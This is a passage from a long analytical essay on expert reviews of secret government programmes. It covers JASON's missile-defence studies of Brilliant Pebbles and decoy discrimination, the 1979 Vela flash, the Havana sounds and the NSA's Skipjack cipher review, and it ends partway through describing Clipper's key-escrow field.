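The Department of Agriculture did this with the study of crop forecasting. In August 2018 Aftergood, who worked for the Federation of American Scientists, asked for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. In March 2019 the department replied that it had found the 133-page report and would release none of it. The department relied on an exemption for internal advice that officials receive before they settle a policy (USDA 2019). An agency can sometimes treat a consultant's report as internal if it asked for the advice, so the department could apply the exemption to JASON's report even though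 JASON is valued mainly for being an outside group.

The exemption covers opinions and recommendations on legal or policy matters. JASON says it does not give policy advice, and a 133-page report on measuring crops seems unlikely to consist entirely of such advice. The department said that releasing the report could confuse the public about its policies and inhibit "free and frank exchange" among its staff and advisers. Aftergood appealed. The study has since become public, and the Federation includes it in its public list.

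Other sponsors have been about as secretive. In 2018 JASON wrote a report on satellite performance for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The report was unclassified, though marked for official use only. After somebody requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, the office classified it. When the National Nuclear Security Administration blacked out the summary of JASON's plutonium study in July 2026, it cited the same exemption for internal advice that the Agriculture Department had used. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* points out that the summaries of two earlier studies on the subject were public.

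Sponsors have a serious argument for this kind of control. An official who suspects a favourite project is failing may be willing to ask JASON about it in private. If the answer had to be public, rivals and members of Congress could use it against the agency, so the official might ask a more comfortable question or none at all. The advisers might also soften their wording if they expected it to be published. Most agencies come to JASON voluntarily, so a rule making every report public could leave it with fewer sponsors and less important questions. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that they ask JASON only when they really want the answer, which fits this argument, although she could get only hypothetical examples from them.

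The argument for privacy explains why the agency wants it better than why the advisers need it. Tenured professors have little to fear from publishing an unwelcome finding about crop surveys. JASON has also worked for sponsors who wanted publicity. In 2019 the National Science Foundation asked it for an unclassified report on foreign interference in university research that people could circulate and debate. And when Congress orders a study, as it did on plutonium, the agency has not chosen to ask for advice, so privacy is not needed to keep it willing to ask.

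## Two JASON reviews of missile defence, 1989 and 2010

Sponsors want different things from JASON. In 1989, officials running the missile defence programme that President Reagan had begun hoped JASON would endorse a weapon they already believed in. In 2010, Congress made the agency that had inherited the programme pay for a study of its hardest technical problem.

### Why decoys work in space

A long-range missile's rockets burn for one to five minutes (the boost phase). The missile then releases its warhead, which coasts through space (the midcourse phase) and falls back through the atmosphere (the terminal phase). In an example from a 2012 National Academies study, the rockets of a liquid-fuelled missile fired from central Iran at the US East Coast would burn for about 250 seconds of a 40-minute flight.

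Midcourse gives the defence the most time, and interceptors at a few sites can protect a whole continent. But decoys also work best in midcourse, because with no air to slow them, a light balloon and a heavy warhead released together stay on the same path. They separate when they re-enter the atmosphere, where drag slows light decoys at heights of 70 to 100 kilometres but has little effect on a warhead until it is below about 40 kilometres. By then only defences near the target can intercept the warhead.

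The interceptors carry no explosive. Each releases a kill vehicle, a small craft with its own sensor, which destroys the warhead by steering into it. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that warheads, balloons and spent rocket stages all look like points of light to the sensor until a second or two before impact. In its last second even an advanced kill vehicle could shift its path by only about 20 metres, while the objects may be hundreds of metres or several kilometres apart, so it has to choose its target earlier, mainly from how bright each point is and how it flickers. An attacker who knows this can build decoys that look like the warhead, or disguise the warhead as a decoy.

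A defence that cannot tell a warhead from decoys needs more interceptors. As a made-up example, suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine decoys, and each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying the object it aims at. To have a 0.8 chance of destroying the warhead, the defence must fire one interceptor at each of the ten objects. Firing two at each object raises the chance to 1 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.96, and takes 20 interceptors. If the defence could pick out the warhead, it would need one interceptor for a 0.8 chance and two for a 0.96 chance.

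In general, a defence that fires k interceptors at every object needs k × (d + 1) interceptors against one warhead and d decoys. Its chance of destroying the warhead is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single interceptor succeeds. Adding decoys does not lower this chance as long as the defence has enough interceptors to fire k at every object, but each decoy requires k more. Partial discrimination helps a good deal, since sensors that could rule out five of the nine decoys would halve the number of interceptors needed.

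In 2012 the United States had, or was about to have, 30 ground-based interceptors to protect its own territory. Three missiles like the one in the example would use up all 30 at one shot per object. The chance of stopping all three warheads would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Even this assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they share a design fault, a second shot at an object helps less than the formula implies.

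JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), the unclassified summary of the later study, makes the general point that an attacker with enough time, money and skill can in principle field countermeasures that the defence "cannot handle at any reasonable marginal cost". JASON added that the simplest countermeasure is to launch more missiles at one time and place than the defence can deal with, which requires no decoys.

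### Brilliant Pebbles

One way around the problem is to hit a missile before it releases anything. Brilliant Pebbles was a plan to do this with thousands of small orbiting interceptors that would steer themselves into Soviet missiles while the missiles' rockets were still burning. One interceptor might destroy as many as ten warheads.

*The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom 2004) tells the story in detail. Baucom was the missile defence agency's historian, so he could draw on its papers and people, and he clearly sympathises with the programme. Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to find out whether the country could defend itself against Soviet missiles. In an early design, large satellites each held about ten interceptors. These satellites were expensive, and a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed one along with all its interceptors.

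Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed doing without them. Each pebble would orbit alone and find its own targets, using electronics only a little more advanced than those in video camcorders and scientific workstations. Wood thought 7,000 pebbles was a reasonable number and that mass production might bring the price down to $100,000 each. By May 1989, other estimates ranged from $250,000 to $1 million each.

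Senior officials had largely made up their minds about Brilliant Pebbles before JASON reviewed it. In February 1989 General James Abrahamson, who had just retired as head of the SDI Organization, recommended pursuing the plan aggressively and predicted that the first pebbles could be ready within five years. In June, as JASON was starting work, President George H. W. Bush told the Pentagon to put particular emphasis on promising ideas such as Brilliant Pebbles.

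A 1988 study had already endorsed the concept. Abrahamson ordered the study and members of the SDI Organization's staff took part in it, so Baucom is generous to call it the first systematic evaluation by an independent body. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?*, Charles Infosino, who led the study, also oversaw the Brilliant Pebbles programme. He told the newspaper that with 5,000 to 10,000 pebbles in orbit, none would make an attractive target and losing a few would not matter.

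JASON was further removed from the programme, which made its approval more valuable. O'Dean Judd, the SDI Organization's chief scientist, played a key part in arranging the review. He had analysed Brilliant Pebbles and was certain the concept was sound, and he thought that agreement from a prestigious group would be important validation. Some people opposed asking JASON because they expected it to be biased against the concept. Judd wanted confirmation more than advice, though that does not make the review's findings wrong.

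JASON worked on the study in June and July 1989. It examined whether the pebbles' components and the system for commanding and coordinating them were technically feasible, and it looked at other interceptor designs for comparison. General George Monahan, Abrahamson's successor, had separate groups estimate the cost and play out possible Soviet responses.

On 23 August the physicist John Cornwall, who led the review, briefed Monahan. According to Baucom, who took notes, Cornwall reported no technological "show-stoppers" or fatal flaws. He also said that current technology could probably produce the interceptor, but that technology a couple of years away would produce a better one.

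JASON was more guarded in its written report, dated 3 October. It said that research on this kind of interceptor deserved continuing support and that there did not "appear to be any obvious technological show-stopper". But it named three problems the programme had to address: readily available technology might not perform well enough, commercial electronics were not hardened to survive nearby nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union might have serious countermeasures.

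The first two problems threatened Wood's main selling point. The pebbles were supposed to be cheap because they used parts that anyone could buy, but JASON warned that parts not yet on the market might turn out to be essential. It also listed six types of countermeasure that needed more study, four of them classified. It pointed out that anyone can invent a countermeasure, but finding out which ones work takes detailed engineering, and some would prove too expensive or could themselves be countered. Only a full contest between a team attacking the system and a team defending it, both staffed with the best available people, could settle the matter.

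JASON also saw merit in the design. Pebbles that chose their own targets would do so less efficiently than a central controller, so the system would need more of them. But JASON thought the extra pebbles would probably cost less than the controller, and the system would no longer depend on a few valuable satellites that were hard to defend.

### Conflicting accounts of the review

In June 1990 the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, described the review in the letter that opens the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*. He called Brilliant Pebbles one of the programme's biggest breakthroughs. He wrote that JASON and the Defense Science Board had both recommended continuing with it, had found no technical "showstoppers", and had suggested technical improvements that the programme was making.

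Most of Cheney's account is accurate, but each change from JASON's wording made the findings sound more favourable. He left out the word "obvious" and described problems that the programme had to address as improvements it was already making. He also did not mention countermeasures, which were probably the hardest of the three problems to solve through engineering because the other side would keep changing them.

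Cheney's version is closer to what Cornwall apparently said in August than to what JASON wrote in October. Officials often hear a study's findings before they can read them, and briefings easily lose qualifications. The programme may also have influenced the wording more directly. Baucom, citing emails that Judd sent him in 2001, writes that it was important for JASON to state its finding in the strongest possible terms, since opponents would otherwise use the report against the programme. The phrase about show-stoppers was meant as a categorical endorsement that the press could not misread. If Judd pressed JASON to use the phrase, the programme helped to word its own endorsement, but Baucom does not say whether he did, and Judd was recalling events from 12 years earlier.

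An article in *Science* in 2019, the year the Pentagon tried to end JASON's contract, gave nearly the opposite account, saying that JASON had judged Brilliant Pebbles unsound. The passages Baucom quotes do not support this, since JASON recommended more research and praised the basic design. They are closer to Cheney's letter but do not fully support it either. JASON had found no reason why the pebbles could never work, but it had not concluded that they would work against an enemy trying to defeat them.

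The full report might change this account. Baucom quotes only its first volume, an executive summary, and the review is not in the Federation of American Scientists' public list of JASON studies. Someone who had read the classified discussion of countermeasures could have reached a more pessimistic view than the summary gives.

Supporters of the programme were still citing JASON's approval decades later. Henry Cooper, who took over the SDI Organization in 1990, cited the review in High Frontier's *Update 1989-90 Brilliant Pebbles Studies!* (2019) as evidence that the Pentagon should build a modern version. Cooper listed the three problems JASON had raised, but he also urged the Pentagon to give no significant weight to more recent reviews, which he considered less competent and less well informed.

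Cooper and others have also pointed to the number of groups that reviewed Brilliant Pebbles in 1989 and found no fundamental flaw. But a Defense Science Board task force met six times that summer with the other groups studying the concept, including JASON, and then cited the examinations by "competent and independent groups" as a point in the design's favour. Reviewers who compare notes before they report can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of separate studies.

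The contest between attackers and defenders that JASON wanted took place in two rounds between July and October 1989. According to its findings, Brilliant Pebbles would face the same countermeasures as the other space-based parts of the planned defence and had no special problems. This was only limited reassurance, because the programme had worried that the garages were vulnerable in orbit.

*ASATs vs Brilliant Pebbles*, a less reassuring paper from Wood's own laboratory, compares the cost of the pebbles with that of small ground-based rockets that could shoot them down. If the pebbles had no defences, the cost ratio would favour the attacker by at least 40 to 1 in a general war, and by 4 to 1 in a war of attrition. The advantage is probably larger in a general war because the attacker needs to clear only the pebbles overhead, as most of the others are out of range. Giving the pebbles decoys,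 defensive rockets or the ability to dodge was not clearly worth the cost.

Since the mid-1980s, the government's test for missile defences had been that they must survive attack and that adding to them must cost less than the attacker's response. On the laboratory's figures, undefended pebbles would have failed this test badly. JASON's review found no obvious show-stopper, but it covered technical feasibility and left open whether the pebbles could pass the government's test.

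Nobody built enough of the system to find out. *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, concluded that estimates of the pebbles' effectiveness rested on many unproven assumptions. The SDI Organization had simulated 40 kinds of attack, but it had to assume, for example, how quickly the pebbles would receive permission to fire. Cooper replied that relying on assumptions was normal engineering practice at an early stage and that better data would replace them. Two of the first three flight tests, in August 1990 and October 1992, produced little useful data because of faults in the rockets that carried the test equipment, not in the equipment itself.

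By then the programme was losing support in Congress, mainly because of its cost and because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned space-based defences. GAO reported in 1993 that the Pentagon had cut Brilliant Pebbles back to a technology programme. Work on it stopped that December.

### The 2010 study of discrimination

By 2010 the SDI Organization had become the Missile Defense Agency, and the United States had interceptors in service on land and at sea. These interceptors were designed to hit warheads in midcourse, so they had to deal with decoys.

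In a defence act for 2010, Congress ordered JASON to study the "discrimination capabilities and limitations" of the country's missile defences. Congress was thus asking about weaknesses as well as strengths, whereas Team B had been told to find out whether a good case could be made for one side. The Missile Defense Agency paid for the study, and JASON thanked it for "full access to the information we needed". JASON evidently did not feel obstructed, though reviewers cannot know about documents that nobody mentioned to them.

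JASON concentrated on two systems, the ground-based interceptors that protect the United States and the ship-based Aegis system, which the Pentagon also planned to install on land. It left out defences that work in the boost and terminal phases, where discrimination matters less.

The study produced seven findings. The agency had been hitting its test warheads, but often in conditions that did not challenge its ability to tell warheads from other objects. The radars it had developed, such as a large one based at sea, were effective. Much was still unknown about which countermeasures would work in practice. Aegis was technically sound against past threats, but more dangerous ones, such as raids by several missiles at once, were rapidly replacing them. The agency was not "agile and flexible" and might have trouble keeping up with an opponent's decoys. In some areas it was not spending its money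 where the threat was growing. It had no American rival with the expertise and authority to test and challenge its technical programmes.

The third finding also applies to critics who assume that any attacker can field perfect decoys. They too go beyond the evidence, because a decoy that looks convincing on paper may fail to inflate, or may behave differently from a warhead in flight. The agency's own tests could have provided some of the missing evidence, and JASON's summary helps to explain why they had not. The Pentagon had exempted the agency from some of its usual rules on buying and testing weapons because the missile threat was growing so quickly. As a result, the agency tested to meet a schedule, and a failed test was hard to repeat. A board of senior officials set up in 2007 had improved the programme, but mostly in ways that helped the agency hit warheads and learn from doing so.

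Published details of the tests support JASON's first finding. In the late 1990s, according to Wright, kill vehicles flew past a set of objects to record what they looked like and could not distinguish some of them from the mock warhead. In later tests, the agency left out the decoys that had been hard to distinguish.

The first real intercept attempt, in 1999, used a single balloon as a decoy, and it appeared about six times as bright as the warhead. The kill vehicle also carried a description of each object it would see, which a real attacker would be unlikely to supply. In a test the following year, the balloon did not inflate properly. General Ronald Kadish, the head of the programme, was filmed saying, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," and he added that this was a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody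 learned how serious the problem was.

Wright worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised these tests, and some of his evidence comes from studying the agency's videos. But JASON, which had full access to the agency's information, reached much the same judgement. The agency could truthfully say that it had hit a warhead in the presence of decoys, and an outsider without the details could easily conclude that it had solved the problem of decoys. A company's announcement that an unreleased AI model had passed its safety tests could likewise be true but uninformative if the company didn't say how hard the tests were.

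### The Red Team and the Black Team

Outsiders had changed the agency's mind about decoys once before. With the agency's support, the Institute for Defense Analyses, JASON's first host, assembled a Red Team of scientists from outside the agency to challenge its theory of how to tell warheads from countermeasures. The team began with no inside knowledge of the agency's technology. The agency later gave them that knowledge, and they continued as the Black Team.

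JASON describes this arrangement only in a footnote, but it is one of the more useful ideas in the summary. Reviewers who start without inside knowledge are in roughly the position of a foreign missile designer, and they have not yet absorbed the agency's assumptions. If they had received full access on the first day, they might have adopted the agency's view of the problem and kept it. But while they lack access, the agency can dismiss their objections by saying that they do not know how the system really works. Once they have full access, the agency can no longer say this, and the reviewers can drop the objections that turn out to be wrong.

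The Black Team's recommendations led the agency to change its approach radically in 2006. It abandoned some long-held assumptions and adopted a more realistic view of what an attacker could do. JASON credited the agency with accepting the criticism and starting new programmes at once.

The agency had paid for independent challenge and acted on it, but by then it had already installed a great deal of expensive equipment designed around the old assumptions, and it could not readily change its existing contracts. JASON feared that the agency's new plans would fall behind the threat.

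JASON therefore recommended a more permanent arrangement, in which the agency would form alliances with government-sponsored laboratories and academic groups that had outstanding expertise and full inside knowledge of its programmes. The agency would pay these groups, but they would act independently within its broad mission rather than work to detailed specifications like ordinary contractors. They would review the agency's plans, propose alternatives and supply Red Teams. JASON also wanted an independent agency to design countermeasures, simulate them and, where it seemed justified, build them and fly them in intercept tests. A separate group of statisticians would work out how best to use the interceptors, including against raids.

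JASON is itself an academic group that the agency pays to review its work, so it was recommending more work for bodies rather like itself. The plan was also weak because the reviewers would depend on the agency for money, information and a place in its tests, and the agency could withdraw any of these if it disliked the results. JASON's answer, as far as the summary gives one, was to use several institutions instead of one. That would help if some of them could afford to lose the work, as JASON could when it refused DARPA's three candidates in 2002.

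### What happened afterwards

JASON's unclassified summary is dated August 2010, but the government did not release it until 3 October 2016, under the Freedom of Information Act. In the meantime, the Missile Defense Agency carried out three more tests of its ground-based interceptors. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the summary, wrote that it was not immediately clear whether anyone had acted on JASON's recommendations.

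The later tests suggest that the agency did not act quickly on the most important criticism. Between the study and the end of 2018, it tried four times to intercept a target with the ground-based system. Two attempts failed, one in 2010 because of a problem with the kill vehicle and one in 2013 because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. The 2014 test appears to have included two decoys, but the agency itself rated the discrimination task as close to the minimum. In the 2017 test, Wright found what looked like a single decoy, much dimmer than the warhead. By January 2019 the agency had not tested the system against a tumbling warhead, which is harder to hit because its brightness keeps changing, although it had planned to do so as early as 2001.

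Easy tests are reasonable while an interceptor is still unreliable. Engineers learn little from adding a difficult decoy at that stage, because they may not be able to tell which problem caused a miss. Two of the four tests after JASON's study failed for more basic reasons. But the United States had put these interceptors into service in 2004, and by 2018 it was still relying on them without having tested them against a realistic decoy.

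Other reviewers soon agreed with JASON about the importance of the problem. Gard (2012), in *Missile Defense Intercepts in Space*, describes a study that a Defense Science Board task force finished in September 2011. The Pentagon had asked whether interceptors could reach missiles just after the boost phase, before the missiles had finished releasing their warheads and decoys. The task force concluded that interceptors could not realistically do this. It also warned repeatedly that discrimination in space was "still not a completely solved problem", and that shooting at "missile junk or decoys" would have devastating results.

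Gard, who wanted the Pentagon to suspend deployment, read the first of those phrases as a polite understatement. The Pentagon chooses the members of the Defense Science Board, yet the board told it plainly that a favoured plan would not work and that a central problem remained. Gard could quote the board's study within four months, nearly five years before the public could read the summary from JASON, which selects its own members.

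The National Academies examined the agency's work in more depth. Congress had asked them to compare boost-phase defences with the alternatives. Their committee found that any practical system would need midcourse discrimination, and that the agency had to take the problem far more seriously.

Over 40 years the United States had recorded how warheads, decoys and debris in flight look to optical sensors, but much of this data had not been analysed. The agency appeared to have stopped nearly all its effective analysis of such data several years earlier, ostensibly to save money. When the committee asked about the results of two large measurement programmes, it could not find anyone at the agency able to show or explain them. This is a specific example of the misplaced spending that JASON had described in general terms.

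The committee was more hopeful than critics such as Gard, and thought adequate discrimination was achievable in the near term against countries such as North Korea and Iran. It wanted radar and the kill vehicle's sensor to observe the objects together for as long as possible, and the defence to shoot, look at the result and shoot again only at what was left.

In the earlier example, this second step would let the defence reach its 0.96 chance of destroying the warhead with about 12 interceptors on average instead of 20, because the first ten would leave an average of two of the ten objects intact. The defence would need time for a second shot and would have to see which objects it had already hit. The committee added that nobody can say once and for all whether a missile defence will work against countermeasures, because this depends on how much each side spends and what it knows about the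 other.

The committee was much more negative about attacking missiles in the boost phase. It accepted that this was possible in principle but found it impractical from land, sea, air or space for every mission it considered. Interceptors in orbit would cost at least ten times as much over their lifetime as any alternative. This does not contradict JASON's 1989 verdict, because Monahan had asked JASON mainly whether the technology was feasible, while Congress asked the National Academies whether such systems were feasible, practical and affordable.

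Interest in destroying missiles before they release decoys has continued after all these reviews. In January 2019 the Pentagon announced a six-month study of interceptors in orbit, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that was to include them. Decoys are one of the best arguments for putting interceptors in space, since a missile destroyed while its rockets are burning never releases any. But the shield would still need to distinguish warheads from decoys, because any missile that got past the first layer could release its decoys.

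The 2012 study also identified two ways for an attacker to get missiles past that first layer. One is to use solid-fuelled missiles, which burn out sooner, so the defence needs many more satellites to be sure of having one close enough. The other is to launch several missiles together and use up the interceptors within reach.

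## Reviews of secret intelligence evidence and a secret cipher

Missile interceptor tests take place in the open sky, and Wright learned a good deal about them from videos. Outsiders can't see a spy satellite's data or a secret cipher, so they have to trust the reviewers' conclusions until somebody releases the material. In four cases, enough material has become public to compare those conclusions with later open work.

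### The flash over the South Atlantic

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light from somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere flash twice because the shock wave heats the surrounding air, which turns opaque and hides the fireball until the air cools.

According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a history website, other evidence confirmed all 41 earlier Vela detections of this kind. But this satellite had outlived its planned lifespan, and its sensor for the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion no longer worked. Israel and South Africa were also the obvious suspects, and President Carter would have come under pressure to act if his government had accepted the detection.

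At the request of the National Security Council, the White House asked a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina of MIT whether a nuclear explosion had caused the flash. The panel, which included the JASON member Panofsky, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980), the memo in which Carter's science adviser passed on the final report, lists the reasons: there was no persuasive supporting evidence, earlier non-nuclear signals had shared some features of nuclear ones, and this signal contained discrepancies.

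The main discrepancy was between the satellite's two light sensors. A distant explosion should look much the same to both, but their readings did not match during the second flash. The panel took this as a hint that the light came from close by, and suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

The 41 confirmed detections are weaker evidence against this idea than they look. If one such signal in 15 were a false alarm, a run of 41 genuine ones would still happen about 6 per cent of the time. Established nuclear powers also carried out the earlier explosions, and their tests were easy to confirm in other ways. On the other hand, the meteoroid's debris would have had to match the timing of both flashes, whereas the earlier non-nuclear signals had matched only some features of an explosion.

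Other scientists with access to secret data disagreed with Ruina's White House panel. The National Security Archive (2016) published a report by a smaller panel, sponsored by the CIA. That panel had found that a nuclear test was likely, days before the White House panel called one unlikely. More evidence emerged in 1980, and a senior intelligence official dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash" influenced by political considerations.

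The government's laboratories also studied the flash. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *22 September 1979 Event Report Draft* (1979) was one of a series of studies by intelligence agencies, laboratories and contractors. Universe Today reports that Los Alamos researchers have held to their own view of the event over the years. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sounds that it thought fitted an explosion near the sea surface. According to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*, Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a weapon.

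Later unclassified research has mostly supported the view that the flash was a nuclear test. Researchers have reanalysed the light signal and the underwater sounds, and pointed to traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered that autumn. The failure to find fallout at the time is also weaker evidence against a test than it may seem. In the Wilson Center's *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019), a member of the panel explained that analysts had located the flash by elimination, because no other satellite reported it. This left an enormous stretch of ocean to search.

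The panel's verdict looks weaker now than in 1980, but no one has admitted to a test and the question is still disputed. The office that appointed the panel had a political reason to want the answer it got, as Team B's sponsors did. But the panel gave physical reasons that others could check once they had the data, and there is no good evidence that its members hid anything. The greater failure was that the public learned the White House panel's view in 1980, while the CIA-sponsored panel's report stayed unpublished for another 36 years.

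### Gravitational waves as a threat

JASON had an easier task in 2008, when it told intelligence staff that high-frequency gravitational waves posed no threat. Gravitational waves are ripples in space that accelerating masses produce. Enthusiasts had suggested that a foreign power might use the high-frequency kind to send messages through the Earth, see underground or propel a spacecraft.

JASON needed almost no secret information to rule this out. By a standard textbook estimate, a source radiates gravitational waves with a power of roughly (G/c⁵) × P², where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, and P is the rate at which energy moves back and forth inside the source. G/c⁵ is about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ per watt. A machine that moved energy back and forth at a rate of one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, would radiate about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ watts. If it had run since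 the beginning of the universe, it would have radiated about as much energy as 30 particles of visible light.

Gravitational waves from even the strongest natural sources are barely detectable. In 2015 the LIGO observatory made the first direct detection of such waves, which came from two merging black holes. The merger turned about three times the Sun's mass into gravitational waves, yet they changed the length of LIGO's four-kilometre arms by only a small fraction of the width of a proton. Those waves had a far lower frequency than the supposed weapons would use, but the detection gave no reason to think that useful waves could be made in a laboratory.

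Open scrutiny added little here, because any competent physicist could have reached JASON's answer from published theory. The intelligence agencies needed someone to do the calculation and tell them the result plainly. JASON advised them to routinely have independent scientists check hypothetical threats of this kind.

### The sounds in Havana

From late 2016, American diplomats in Havana reported strange noises followed by dizziness, headaches and difficulty concentrating. Many people suspected a weapon. The State Department asked JASON to examine the evidence, including recordings the diplomats had made, and JASON finished a secret report in November 2018.

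JASON concluded that insects most probably made the sounds in eight of the original 21 incidents, and the best match was the Indies short-tailed cricket. It considered it highly unlikely that microwaves or ultrasound were involved. It did not determine what had made people ill, but suggested that psychological effects might explain some of the illness.

Two biologists, Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Zapata, had been working on the same puzzle in public. In January 2019 they announced that a recording the Associated Press had released in 2017 matched the call of the same cricket, once they allowed for echoes inside a building. They had not seen JASON's report, so the agreement is good evidence that both groups were right about that sound. They needed only the recording, a collection of insect calls and some knowledge of crickets.

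JASON's report remained secret until September 2021, when BuzzFeed News obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. By then a National Academies committee, which lacked access to much of the classified material, had judged pulsed radio energy the most plausible explanation for some of the symptoms. In 2022 a panel working for the intelligence agencies also found pulsed electromagnetic energy plausible in some cases. In 2023 most of those agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible.

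These verdicts do not all contradict one another, because crickets could have made the sounds even if something else caused the illnesses. JASON's conclusions were well supported on the sounds and much less so on the patients. JASON also gave reasons to doubt the microwave explanation, but for nearly three years other experts could neither use those reasons nor point out mistakes in them. Surely somebody could have published an analysis of insect noises sooner.

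### The 1993 review of Skipjack

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency.

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of ones and zeros. A good cipher stays secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, so academic cryptographers usually publish their designs and invite others to attack them. The NSA would not publish its Skipjack cipher, and many people suspected that it was weak or contained a hidden way in. The president therefore directed that outside experts see the confidential details and report their findings publicly.

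The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 experts to review the cipher. They had to obtain a security clearance and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

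All five knew the subject well, but the government had chosen whom to ask, and the conditions may have deterred the people who were most suspicious of it. Sandia is a government weapons laboratory. AT&T was building a secure telephone around the Clipper chip, and Maher kept working on the telephone during the review. This doesn't show that they were biased, but a sceptic would have found the panel more convincing if it had included a known opponent of Clipper.

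The five reviewers had generous access. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes a three-day meeting in June at a centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, JASON's first host. Skipjack's designer explained the whole algorithm and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA team that had tried to break it described its work. The reviewers then worked separately, met for another three days in July and issued their report on 28 July, five weeks after they started.

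The reviewers began with the simplest attack, trying every key. Skipjack's keys are 80 bits long, so there are 2⁸⁰ of them, or about a trillion trillion. One processor of a Cray supercomputer would have needed more than 400 billion years to try them all. The reviewers also considered a hypothetical machine with 1.2 billion special chips, at a dollar each, which might do it in a year.

They then compared Skipjack with the existing government standard, DES, whose keys are 56 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so Skipjack's 24 extra bits gave it 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as many keys to search. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for breaking Skipjack to cost what breaking DES cost in 1993. Nobody had publicly shown that they could break DES, so the reviewers saw no significant risk from this kind of attack for 30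 to 40 years.

The arithmetic is right, but DES was a weaker benchmark than the reviewers assumed. Schneier (1999) reported in his cryptography newsletter that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine in 1998 for $220,000 that could break DES in four and a half days on average. By the reviewers' rule about costs, a similar machine would have cost about $2.2 million in 1993, which many governments could have afforded. By 2029, the same budget would be enough to break Skipjack, so the upper end of the reviewers' estimate of 30 to 40 years was optimistic. Skipjack was still far stronger than DES, and the 1998 machine would have taken some 200,000 years to find a Skipjack key.

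### How far the reviewers relied on the NSA

Shortcuts, which use a flaw in a cipher to find the key without trying every possible key, are much harder to rule out. The reviewers admitted they had no time for an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's, which would have taken many years of work. They concentrated instead on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher.

According to the NSA, dozens of evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year, and they included newcomers not yet influenced by the agency's habits. The NSA said the designers had changed the cipher in response. The head of the evaluation concluded that it "can only be broken by brute force". The five outsiders would have put in only about six months of work between them, even if all of them had worked full-time from the first meeting to the report.

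The reviewers spent some of that time on their own tests. Brickell specified a set, and Denning refined and ran them at the NSA, with suggestions from the academic cryptographer Martin Hellman. The tests, which Skipjack passed, checked whether its output looked random and whether it bore any relation to the key or the message. According to the *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993), one set examined the cipher's cycles, the loops that appear when a computer repeatedly feeds a function's output back into it.

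Tests like these catch crude mistakes, but a cipher with random-looking output can still have a structural weakness that an attacker can exploit. The reviewers therefore also looked for weak keys, tried the keys made entirely of zeros and entirely of ones, and checked for the symmetry that halves the work of searching DES's keys. They also considered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and follows how that difference changes inside the cipher. They found no attack of these kinds that was faster than trying every key.

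However, NSA staff helped to program and run the tests, on the agency's own computer. Skipjack's designer also worked closely with the reviewers when they compared it with the ciphers that protect classified information. His help was useful and nobody else could have provided it, but it meant that he was explaining to his reviewers why they should trust his work.

Brickell and colleagues concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack. They were candid about how they reached this view, but six months of work could not support so strong a conclusion on its own. Most of their confidence must have come from the NSA's evaluation. If the agency had overlooked a weakness or deliberately hidden one, the reviewers would probably have had little chance of finding it.

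The reviewers accepted that Skipjack had to stay classified, partly to protect the NSA's design techniques and partly to stop people from building devices without the built-in police access. But they also wrote that the cipher's strength against attack did not depend on this secrecy, which would mean that publishing it would not help anyone break it. The public could check this claim only if the NSA published the cipher.

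### Blaze and the escrow flaw

The five reviewers had also planned to evaluate Clipper's key escrow system, which would let police decrypt communications. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's master key. NSA staff briefed the reviewers on the system in June 1993, but parts of it were still being designed, so the reviewers left it to a later report.

When two Clipper devices connected, the sender transmitted a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field, or LEAF. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short code for detecting errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block. Police who intercepted it could read the serial number, obtain that chip's master key from the two agencies, recover the conversation's key and listen. The receiving chip was designed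 not to decrypt anything until it received a LEAF with a valid checksum, so that users would have to send one.

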